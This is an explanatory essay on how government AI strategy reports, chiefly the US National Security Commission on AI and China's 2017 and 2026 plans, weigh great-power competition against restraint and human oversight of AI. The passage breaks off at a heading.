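# How government AI strategy reports treat competition between great powers and the oversight of AI

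## What AI strategy reports are and the words they use

An AI strategy report is a public document in which a government, commission or legislature recommends or announces national policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Many governments have published one since 2017. A typical report proposes spending on research, chips and skills, and suggests some rules for uses of AI that raise concern. Reports from the United States, China and Britain also take positions on two harder questions: how far AI policy should serve competition with a rival state, and how much control people should keep over the resulting systems.

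### Who writes the reports and whom they bind

A president's plan and a consultant's study can look much alike, down to the numbered recommendations, but they carry very different authority.

When Congress wants outside advice on a difficult subject, it can create a temporary commission by statute. The Congressional Research Service's guide *Congressional Commissions* (2026) counts 174 of them between 1989 and 2025. Members of Congress choose at least some of the commissioners, who are usually subject experts, current or former officials, or members of the public. The commissioners typically write a final report and disband. Some have had less than six months to finish, others three years or more. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2021, was one of these commissions. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, its executive director, Bajraktari,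 described its mission from Congress as maintaining the American advantage in AI, a goal set before the commission held any hearings.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), by contrast, is a standing body. According to USCC's *About Us* page, Congress created it in October 2000 to report every year on how economic ties with China affect national security. The party leaders in the Senate and the House each appoint three of its twelve members to renewable two-year terms. Commissioners need no technical background. In USCC's *Taylor Budowich Appointed to U.S.-China Commission*, the chair and vice chair welcomed a new colleague for his "deep government and public relations expertise". Because USCC's remit is China, the AI chapter of its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November, is in a part titled "China's Technology Ambitions".

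Government bodies also buy studies. The buyer picks the contractor and the question, and the contractor writes the text. The buyer is not committed to following the study's advice. In August 2026, for instance, USCC released a study of the Dalai Lama's succession by Michael Schiffer of the firm Sankhara Strategies. The State Department paid for a study of AI risks, published in 2024, that called for legal limits.

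Government officials draft an executive strategy, and a president or cabinet approves it. The same officials can then tell their departments to carry it out, so it has more immediate force than a commission's report. Outsiders still try to shape the text. OpenAI and Google, for example, both answered a government request for ideas before the White House published its 2025 AI plan. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

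In a parliamentary inquiry, a committee of legislators picks a subject, takes evidence from ministers and outsiders, and publishes its conclusions. MPs in the British House of Commons have elected most committee chairs since 2010, and each party's MPs choose the other members. By convention, the government replies within two months, though it is free to disagree.

Most recommendations are therefore not binding when published. A commission's recommendations are "only advisory", in the words of the Congressional Research Service, until Congress or the executive acts on them. This requires a budget, a statute, an executive order or a regulation, and sometimes more than one of these, since Congress can authorise a programme in one law and then not fund it in another. Military base closures were an exception. Five times between 1988 and 2005, Congress let a commission list bases to close or reorganise.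 Once the president had approved the list, it took effect automatically unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list. Congress gave the 2021 AI commission no such power.

Even a binding measure may not last. In a January 2025 rule, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that writes export rules, widened its controls on advanced chips and added controls on the weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) of certain advanced AI models. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, now lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

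### Competition and restraint

The competition-centred argument holds that the first duty of AI policy is to stay ahead of a rival state. The restraint-centred argument holds that the first duty is to limit or slow dangerous development or use, whether one country does so alone or several agree to it. Since these are claims about priorities, people on both sides can support the same measure. Take an invented recommendation:

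> Any company that trains one of the most powerful AI models must register the project with the government and protect the finished model against theft.

An official who worries about China can defend this recommendation because a rival that steals a model gains years of work. An official who worries about the technology can defend it because the government would learn who is training what, and criminals would find it harder to get hold of a dangerous model. The two will disagree later, if a registered project gives alarming results in testing while the rival is, according to intelligence reports, six months behind. The official who worries about China will be tempted to let the project continue, while the other will want it stopped. The text of a recommendation can hide this disagreement completely, so it helps to look for passages on what should happen when speed and safety conflict.

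One version of the competition-centred argument is that safety rules are the obstacle. Abiri, a law professor, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three premises: a lead won through speed will last, rules slow companies down substantially, and extra speed adds more to national security than oversight would. He rejects all three. He disputes the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. His breakdown is useful even to readers who disagree with him, because it shows what a defender of the argument has to prove. It does not cover every competition-centred proposal, since a government can pay for laboratories or tighten controls on chip sales without cutting any safety rules.

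In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue for restraint because the United States might lose an AI race, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of the AI. They want Washington to put safety first, both on its own and together with others. They reason partly from the claim that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, so readers who doubt that claim will find their argument less persuasive.

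### What AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. Definitions of AGI vary. Rendall and colleagues define it as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In 2024, USCC defined it as systems as good as or better than human capabilities, and USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) repeats that wording. MeriTalk, a trade news site, gives the fuller version, in which the systems must reach that level in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Matching people in general is very different from outperforming the best specialist at everything, so a government paying for a programme to acquire AGI would need to know which of the two it was buying.

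Experts also disagree about when AGI will arrive. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that the predicted dates have quickly moved earlier since then, and that a few writers think AGI is already here.

USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) applies the term "frontier model" to the most capable AI models available at a given time, so a rule for frontier models covers different systems from one year to the next. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so its developer cannot take it back after release.

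### Race framing and the security dilemma

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between countries with a winner and a loser. USCC's 2025 annual report has a clear example. In a passage quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the commissioners wrote that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy". Writers who use race framing predict that the lead will be decisive, and they usually assume that the other side is racing too.

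Critics have challenged that assumption. One, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), calls the US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. The critic adds that many who promote the story stand to gain from it. Their evidence therefore needs careful checking, but they could still be right.

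A narrower dispute concerns the word "arms". Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses across the economy and is not a specific weapon. Some write "technology race" instead. They accept that such a race could include an arms race in military AI.

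Even if the AI race began as a fiction, it could become real through the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022) traces the term to John Herz in 1950. For example, if one government starts a crash AI programme purely as insurance, a rival that cannot be sure of the motive could start one too, giving the first government evidence of hostile intent that it lacked before.

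Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains when states can escape that dilemma. They are more likely to cooperate when being exploited would do them little harm, when mutual cooperation would benefit them greatly, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Framing AI development as a race makes all of these conditions harder to meet. Above all, it makes being exploited seem more harmful, because restraint looks reckless to a state that believes coming second means subjection.

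Competition-centred writers can fairly reply that Jervis was explaining conflict between states whose goals are fundamentally compatible, as Charles Glaser points out in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*. A state that wants to dominate its neighbours will not relax because they show restraint. Much of the disagreement over AI policy is about which sort of rival China is, and technical knowledge of AI does little to settle that.

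Formal models of technology races complicate both positions. Hatz describes one in which investing in safety can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. In the same model, races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

### Compute, export controls and verification

Compute is the computing power that developers need to train or run AI models. *Beyond Chips*, a report from the think tank American Action Forum, explains that American policy concentrates on compute because it is scarce and depends on a supply chain that governments can control, whereas China has advantages in data, manufacturing and skilled people. Some steps in that chain have only one supplier. According to USCC's glossary, the Dutch firm ASML is the only producer of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that manufacturers need to make the most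 advanced chips.

Export controls are legal limits on selling technology abroad, here mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. One gap in these controls is distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a competitor's model and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic and OpenAI claim that Chinese laboratories have done this to their models on a large scale. Open models are another gap. *Two Loops*, a paper by USCC researchers, argues that these models reduce the compute China needs to use AI in its factories, so even successful controls on training compute may not stop it from gaining an advantage there.

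People who want an agreement between rivals care about compute because it could help with verification, which means checking that each party keeps its word. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI can't easily be counted, unlike planes or missiles. Chips and data centres are at least physical objects, and Hatz describes proposals to govern the chip supply chain much as nuclear agreements govern fissile material. She also recounts the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear work under an international organisation. According to one account in her review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. China could be similarly suspicious of a chip regime designed by the United States.

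### Three degrees of human oversight

Human oversight means the arrangements by which people authorise, supervise or stop what an AI system does. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, note that the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and that overseers should, for example, detect malfunctions or violations of fundamental rights and step in. How much the person actually does varies enormously. Imagine a ship that defends itself against drones:

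- The system finds a target and an officer approves each shot.
- The system fires by itself while an officer watches and can stop it.
- The captain sets limits beforehand, such as the area, the hours and the types of target, and nobody supervises the individual shots.

The usual labels for human involvement in an AI system's decisions are human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, but people use them loosely. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* reserves "in the loop" for cases where a person approves each decision. The EU's expert group on AI, as summarized by the law firm Pinsent Masons, used it to mean human intervention at every stage of a system's lifecycle. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI, includes a warning that many people who use the phrase fail to define which loop they mean. An officer who approves fifty targets in the morning is in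 a loop of some kind, but may have no part in the decision to strike any one of them. "Human in command" adds to the confusion because it refers to the power to decide when and how to use a system at all, and a commander with that power could still choose any of the three arrangements.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. By that definition, the ship's system is already autonomous when it fires by itself while an officer watches, because the shot goes ahead if the officer does nothing. The officer also needs enough time to veto a shot. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and they warn that people who overlook a system's limitations may rely on it too much. Approving every shot could then become a formality too. Scholars use the phrase "meaningful human control" for this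 problem. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) explains that the concept concerns how much influence a person should have on an action and how cognitively and morally aware that person needs to be.

### Five questions for every report

Reports from different countries and different kinds of author are hard to compare unless the same questions go to each:

1. How much money do the authors ask for, and what would it buy?
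2. Which decisions do they reserve for people, and with what degree of oversight?
3. How do they describe the rival?
4. What would they limit: a kind of model, a use, an export, a weapon?
5. How did critics and officials receive the report, and who followed its advice?

The hardest thing to establish is whether anyone followed a report's advice. A government may do what a commission recommended for its own reasons, or because it was already going to do so. A statute that repeats a report's wording is decent evidence of influence, as is an official's citation of the report when signing an order. A policy that only resembles the recommendation and appears two years later is much weaker evidence.

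## China's 2017 plan and its successors

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Twelve days later four specialists in Chinese technology policy published an English version, now available as *Full Translation* (2017) from DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses such policy.

### Targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

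The State Council set three deadlines, each with a minimum size, in yuan, for the core AI industry and for the related industries it was meant to drive.

| Deadline | Where China should stand | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | 150 billion | 1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | 400 billion | 5 trillion |
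| 2030 | "The world's primary AI innovation center" | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |

On these figures the core industry would grow almost sevenfold in ten years, or about 21% a year. The plan does not define "core" or "related", so officials have a lot of room to decide whether China has met a target.

The yuan figures are target sizes for the industries, and the State Council promised no sum of public money. It told ministries to draw on existing research funds, bring in private investors and give tax breaks to small AI firms. It also put the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge of a set of large research projects. Companies were to choose their own technical approaches, under a principle translated as "market-dominant". In December 2017 the industry ministry followed up with a three-year action plan for AI companies, which appears in English in DigiChina's *Translation*.

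Much of the plan concerns civilian uses of AI, such as farm machinery, hospital diagnosis, traffic control and care for the elderly. In a section on military use, the State Council asks for AI that supports command decisions and defence equipment, and for civilian and military laboratories to share technology with each other.

### Competition and control in the 2017 text

The State Council's 2017 plan said that AI had become "a new focus of international competition". It said developed countries were trying to seize the initiative, so China had to build a "first-mover advantage" of its own, but it named no rival. The plan acknowledged China's weaknesses, including a lack of original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It also invited foreign companies to open AI research centres in China and encouraged Chinese firms to buy companies abroad.

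The 2017 plan's goal of making China the world's primary centre for AI innovation comes close to framing AI as a race, since only one country can hold that position. But the plan does not claim that China would be subjugated if it came second, and it predicts that most of the benefit will come from growth at home.

The plan's stated safety aim is AI development that is "safe, reliable, and controllable", or "secure and controllable" in later passages. The State Council wanted some ethical norms by 2020, then initial laws and the ability to assess and control AI security by 2025. Regulators were to hold designers accountable and supervise how people used the products. They were to focus on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The State Council also promised to study "robot alienation" with other countries.

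The 2017 plan does not name any decision that a person must make, or any result that should stop a project. The phrase "human in the loop" appears only in lists of research topics and technical platforms. The drafters also welcomed AI that can "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" to keep society stable, so some of the control they meant by "controllable" was the state's control over people.

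Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, note that a single Chinese word covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm). An English reader who finds "AI security assessment" in a translated Chinese plan can't tell from the phrase alone whether officials will test for dangerous malfunctions, foreign sabotage or forbidden content.

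### How Washington read the 2030 goal

In Washington, the 2030 goal became standard evidence of an AI race. It was well suited to this use because it had a date and a ranking and came from the top of the Chinese government. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Department of the Air Force, republished the translation in its publication *In Their Own Words*.

Specialists who followed Chinese industry described AI development there as less centrally driven. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called the 2030 goal "attention-grabbing" but pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The translators' commentary, DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017), describes a boom already under way, with chatbot start-ups courting investors and Shanghai metro advertisements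 offering English lessons taught by AI, which suggests that officials were partly catching up with the market.

The goal is good evidence that China's leaders wanted their country to lead in AI, but not that they wanted AGI, which the plan doesn't include in its goals for any of the three dates. The closest it comes to AGI is a research aim, deep in a passage on combining human and machine intelligence, for systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

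### "AI Plus" and the five-year plan

Eight years later the emphasis had moved to getting people to use the technology. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council (2025) told every ministry and province to work AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It set targets for the adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The policy's list of smart devices includes AI-equipped phones, connected cars and home appliances, which makes the targets less startling. The text does not explain what the percentages measure. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats the policy as a continuation of the 2017 roadmap.

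The State Council again gave no spending figure. It promised more fiscal support, "patient capital" and government purchasing. It devoted a section to open-source AI and encouraged universities to count students' contributions to open-source projects towards their degrees. In a section on safety, it addressed hallucinations (false answers presented as fact), biased algorithms and models whose workings nobody can inspect, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It also wanted AI to help with command and decision-making in public safety, but did not specify who must approve the decisions. The document does not mention AGI or an AI race.

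Competition is much more prominent in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets China's priorities for 2026 to 2030. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the National People's Congress adopted the plan at the end of its 5–12 March 2026 session. EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, describes rivalry between major countries as "more intricate and intense than ever" and calls for China to gain the "strategic initiative in fierce international competition".

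Paul Triolo, one of the 2017 translators, finds the new five-year plan sharper and more driven by security than the previous one. His explanation, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short comments by specialists, is that Chinese officials wrote the previous plan before the sweeping American chip controls of 2022 to 2025. This looks like a security dilemma. Washington restricted chips partly because it feared Chinese ambitions, and Beijing responded by trying harder to do without American technology, which Washington can now cite as proof of those ambitions.

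The plan's technology chapters have no budget line for AI. The main spending target is for China's total research and development spending to grow by more than 7% a year. That is a forecast rather than a binding target, and it is lower than the 9.1% growth the plan reports for 2025. The plan also calls for the government to buy computing services and for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters.

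The five-year plan is more specific about safety than the 2017 text. It promises stronger systems for registering algorithms and assessing their security, risk management over the whole life of an AI system, and action against deepfakes. These measures regulate products and companies, and the chapter on regulation contains no rule for a model that turns out to be too dangerous to build.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

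The latest argument began with a phrase in the 15th Five-Year Plan's chapter on computing power and algorithms, which encourages work on agents and robots and then mentions "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the research firm Trivium China, identifies this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium thinks the cautious verb "exploring" may show doubt that building ever larger models is the only route to more general AI, or reluctance to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

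The reference may not be to AGI. Johanna Costigan, a writer who contributed to DigiChina's forum, points out that the Chinese term translates as "general-purpose" AI. That term describes how many tasks a system can do, whereas American definitions of AGI usually compare a system with human intelligence. A commenter in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, adds that the term has been in Chinese plans since 2017. The most likely match in the 2017 translation is an item on "common AI data models and theories", which does not read like a plan to build a superhuman mind. If the commenter is right, the supposed first mention of AGI is partly a product of translation.

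Costigan claims that this clause is the closest the five-year plan comes to AGI. She may be understating it a little, since the drafters also propose, under brain research in a box on frontier science, to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". But they gave neither item a date, a budget or a responsible ministry, which a crash programme would surely need.

#### Racing along other lines

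Many China specialists think that Beijing is competing hard over something other than AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress" because of the industry's constraints and Beijing's priorities. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the five-year plan prioritizes broad use of AI across the economy over an exclusive focus on the frontier. The paper still advises American and European officials to treat the plan as a warning, so a reader can doubt that China is racing toward AGI and still worry about China.

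A shortage of chips helps explain the choice. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, also writing in DigiChina's forum, argues that export controls have pushed officials to get more out of the hardware China already has. A Chinese state-backed think tank puts the country's cloud utilisation rate at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. Many state firms and government offices run their own small data centres and compete for the same limited supply of AI chips. The five-year plan would pool computing power in a national network and send work to the centres with spare capacity.

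Charles Sun, another contributor, interprets DeepSeek's release of its open-weight R1 model under a permissive licence as a commercial bet that, when compute is scarce, a company can give its model away and compete on efficiency. The release also helps the government, which wants Chinese open-source AI to spread.

#### Seeking control of the whole technology

The opposing case is based on how much of the technology Beijing wants to own. In the five-year plan, officials promise "unconventional measures" for breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and advanced materials. Triolo describes the aim as a "sovereign digital stack", with Chinese suppliers at every level from the processor to the application. Researchers also noticed a change of mood. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), Meicen Sun recalls that five years earlier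 Chinese science officials mainly worried about falling too far behind the United States.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. He is struck by how much Chinese and American policy have in common. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, and both want to speed up its development and support open-source models despite the safety risks. The Chinese text uses military metaphors about storming fortified positions. The largest difference he sees is that Beijing relies far more on the state.

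"Control of the whole technology", however, can mean either independence or power over other countries. A government may build its own chips so that no foreigner can cut it off, or so that other countries come to depend on them. The measures look identical for years, and the 2017 plan supports both readings because it discusses China's weaknesses at home alongside a policy of promoting Chinese standards and AI products abroad.

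#### Money and chips in 2026

Specialists describe spending that is large but spread widely. According to Triolo, loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and some banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%. These loans cover far more than AI. Sun lists narrower incentives, such as a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI processors.

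In response, Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips, and the developer Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon processors before the plan was final. Advanced manufacturing remains the weak point, and Schaefer considers it an engineering problem that the state can do little more to speed up. Arcesati warns in *China’s next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing's full commitment to AI does not guarantee success.

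On balance, China is racing to spread AI and to stop relying on American suppliers, and there is little sign of a state programme to reach AGI first. The evidence from 2026 points to shared computing networks, cheap access for small firms and subsidies for domestic hardware. A government trying to reach AGI first would probably direct its scarce chips to one or two laboratories instead and set them a goal with a deadline.

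That judgement could be wrong. A secret programme would not appear in a published plan, and the proposed ultra-large clusters could train a frontier model as easily as they could serve factories. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said he hopes to create AGI, and his company does not need a state target to try. China's focus on adoption supports the premise, which Rendall and colleagues rely on, that the country isn't yet set on racing to superintelligence, but it doesn't guarantee that Beijing would hold back if a Chinese laboratory got close. Janes also reports that the five-year plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, so China's armed forces could gain a great deal from AI that falls well short of AGI.

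Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes American policymakers in March 2026 as "still hotly debating" Beijing's intentions.

### China's proposals for governing AI

China's diplomats have presented their country as the champion of cooperation. On 26 July 2025, a few days after the White House released its own AI plan, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for international AI governance at a conference in Shanghai. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) has 13 points. Most of them concern development: data centres, shared data, open-source software, clean energy and help for poorer countries. Point 10, on safety, proposes risk assessments, testing, different rules for different levels of risk, and the sharing of information about threats. The plan calls for the United Nations to be the main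 channel. It doesn't mention AGI or a race, and it attaches no money to any of the points.

#### The case that the offer is sincere

The proposals follow the State Council's 2017 promise to work with other countries on AI laws and safety, and the Global AI Governance Initiative that President Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023. Several items in point 10, including security assessments and emergency response, also resemble rules that Beijing wants for its own companies, so it is not asking others to accept what it refuses at home. In *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column for the state news agency Xinhua, the policy scholar Liang Zheng (2025) defends the plan along these lines and presents it as the expression of a broad international consensus.

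The drafters backed two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue has since met, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI's attendance at the Global Dialogue*, 2026). The meeting shows that other governments were willing to attend a forum Beijing supported, but not that China brought it about.

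#### The case that it is a bid for influence

*China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American standards body ANSI, describes the plan as reflecting an ambition to shape the rules amid growing technological competition. Much of the plan would benefit China commercially. Poorer countries that accept help with data centres and training may later buy Chinese equipment. The plan's request to "reduce and remove technology barriers" would put pressure on American chip controls if the United States took it seriously. In the five-year plan, the Chinese government goes further by proposing a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and an AI platform for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme.

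The message also reaches its intended audience. *Toward a Shared Future*, a report by Kenya's public broadcaster KBC, relays a Chinese spokesman's description of AI as "a global public good" and of the plan as China's contribution to governing it.

Both readings can be true, since governments often propose rules that they believe in and also profit from. But the Action Plan offers little restraint. It sets no limit on the size or abilities of a model and does not mention military AI. It proposes no inspections, and its principles include respect for national sovereignty, which a government could later invoke to keep inspectors out. China could sign everything in the document without delaying any of its models. A proposal that required a concession from Beijing, such as opening its largest data centres to foreign inspectors in return for the same access abroad, would be much stronger evidence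 that it is willing to hold back.

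## The US National Security Commission on AI, 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, through section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for the 2019 fiscal year. Its mandate, quoted in the *Preface* to its final report, was to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for American security and defence. Congress also told the commission to examine ethical concerns and the risks of military use, but these were two subjects on a long list that began with national competitiveness.

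The commissioners started work in spring 2019 and published their final report on 1 March 2021. It runs to about 750 pages, according to the American Institute of Physics, and comes with draft legislation and draft executive orders. The commissioners had already sent Congress several shorter reports, because they thought AI was changing too quickly to save all their advice for the end.

### The commissioners and their employers

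Members of Congress nominated twelve of the fifteen commissioners, the Defense Department two and the Commerce Department one, according to NSCAI's published list of nominations. NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios* lists where they worked when the report came out.

| Background | Commissioners |
|---|---|
| Technology companies | Safra Catz (chief executive, Oracle); Eric Horvitz (chief scientific officer, Microsoft); Andy Jassy (chief executive, Amazon Web Services); Andrew Moore (head of AI, Google Cloud) |
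| Investment and philanthropy | Eric Schmidt, chair (co-founder of Schmidt Futures, former chief executive of Google); Chris Darby (chief executive of In-Q-Tel, which invests for the intelligence agencies); Gilman Louie (partner, Alsop Louie Partners) |
| Research institutes and universities | Steve Chien (Jet Propulsion Laboratory); Kenneth Ford (Institute for Human & Machine Cognition); José-Marie Griffiths (president, Dakota State University); William Mark (SRI International); Jason Matheny (director, CSET) |
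| Former senior officials | Robert Work, vice chair (former deputy secretary of defence); Mignon Clyburn (former member of the Federal Communications Commission); Katharina McFarland (former assistant secretary of defence, now a director of the contractor SAIC) |

Critics saw a conflict of interest. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who had helped organise protests there against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, called the commission "extraordinarily conflicted". In *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021), she said the commission's work could bring large technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars. The four companies in the first row of the table all sell cloud computing, and the commissioners wanted the government to pay for shared access to cloud computing, among other things.

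Five months after his appointment, Schmidt invested in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI to manage freight. Newsio (2022), in a story from CNBC, reported that this was the first of a handful of direct investments. The reporters found no sign that he had broken any ethics rule or law, and they noted that Congress had designed the commission as an outside group of people from industry. This rebuts the charge of misconduct but not Whittaker's complaint, which was about the commission's design.

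The commission also faced a dispute over secrecy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, pursued the commission's records in *EPIC v. AI Commission*. The papers that EPIC (2020) obtained under the Freedom of Information Act include short biographies of the commissioners marked "do not disseminate", which suggests that staff treated even harmless papers as confidential.

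The commissioners reply in their preface that they streamed five public meetings online, about 15 hours in all, and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. They also cite more than 2,500 pages released in response to information requests, but these are weaker evidence of openness than the meetings and drafts, because the law gives people a right to request records and at least one requester went to court.

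### American predominance "under threat"

The commissioners were convinced that AI would bring enormous power to the companies and countries that used it, and that the United States could fall behind, according to the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*. They wrote that American technological predominance was "under threat" for the first time since the Second World War. They believed China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China an AI peer in many areas and already the leader in some applications.

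The commissioners framed AI almost purely as a race. They wrote that China was "determined to win" the contest, and claimed that advances in AI build on one another and give large advantages to whoever moves first. The narrowing performance gap that Abiri cites supports their forecast that China could catch up, but it is evidence against their claim about first movers.

The commissioners argued that armed forces that defend themselves without AI will lose, because drone swarms, missiles and AI-guided cyberattacks can move faster than people can respond. If that is right, a rule that a person must approve each defensive action could be fatal for the side that follows it. The argument for buying AI quickly is therefore also an argument against supervising it closely, and the commissioners had to reconcile quick adoption with close supervision when they wrote about weapons.

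#### "AI-ready" by 2025

The commissioners thought that the armed forces could lose their technical advantage within ten years, so they said the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies should be "AI-ready" by 2025. In NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, readiness means, in part, that members of the armed forces have basic digital skills and access to the software and digital infrastructure they need. To get there, the Pentagon would have to build shared computing systems, change how it buys technology and get rid of equipment poorly suited to AI-enabled warfare. It would also have to define a common network for all the services by the end of 2021.

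Schmidt and Work described the shortage of skilled people as the greatest obstacle. They wanted a Digital Service Academy to train technologists for government, as military academies train officers, and a civilian reserve of experts who would work for the government part-time.

The commission asked Pentagon leaders to set the performance goals for the 2025 readiness target themselves, so outsiders had no fixed test for judging whether the military had met it.

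#### Competing without a complete break

The commissioners wanted to keep some ties with China. They wrote that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce", in a passage Klein quoted in the *South China Morning Post*. Schmidt and Work were also willing to "race together" with partners on projects such as vaccines. In the January 2021 draft, the commissioners proposed a regular high-level dialogue with China on science and technology, according to Information Age.

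The commissioners wanted to restrict some kinds of trade and research. They argued that the United States should stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and coordinate with allies on export controls for the machines that make them. They also wanted investors from competitor countries to disclose more and officials to check visa applicants more closely. Schmidt and Work were especially worried that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made most of the world's most advanced chips.

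The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* (2021) doubts that a partial break with China can stay limited. The commissioners wanted to keep out researchers from institutions with any link to the Chinese military and to monitor the finances of American academics with ties to Chinese universities. The article questions whether officials could do this without discriminating against Chinese scholars in general.

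The chip controls the United States has imposed since 2022 resemble the commission's advice, and China responded by pushing harder for self-sufficiency. The commission's middle course depended on China distinguishing limited controls from an attempt to hold it back, but a lead of two chip generations is hard to present as anything other than such an attempt.

### The money

Schmidt and Work described $40 billion for federal AI research as "a modest down payment" and envisioned hundreds of billions of dollars in federal spending in the coming years. For comparison, they cited the $10 billion that Congress committed to the interstate highways in 1956, worth about $96 billion in 2021.

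NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* breaks the requests down by agency. These are some of the main ones, along with the smaller sums for oversight:

| Proposal | Amount requested |
|---|---|
| AI research outside defence | $2 billion in fiscal 2022, doubling each year to $32 billion in 2026 |
| Defence AI research | $8 billion a year |
| National Technology Foundation | $1 billion in 2022, rising to $20 billion in 2026 |
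| Grants for chip factories | $15 billion in total |
| Technology for the intelligence agencies | $1 billion a year for about ten years |
| New National Defense Education Act | $8.2 billion, once |
| Thirty more AI research institutes | $200 million a year for three years |
| Digital Service Academy | $40 million to start |
| Officials responsible for the proper use of AI in security agencies | $21.5 million a year |
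| Independent testing of security-related AI that could affect people in the United States | $1.2 million a year |

The commissioners do not say what the $40 billion covers, but it is most likely the $32 billion for civilian research plus the $8 billion for defence. That makes it an annual budget to reach by the middle of the decade, not a five-year total, since the civilian increases alone add up to $62 billion between 2022 and 2026. Some rows in the table also overlap. For instance, the proposed National Technology Foundation would receive part of the civilian AI money and also work on seven other fields, including biotechnology and quantum computing.

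On top of the factory grants, the commissioners wanted about $19 billion over five years for research, advanced packaging and a national semiconductor centre. That brought the chip requests to $34 billion, close to the "perhaps $35 billion" in the letter from Schmidt and Work.

#### Why the government should pay

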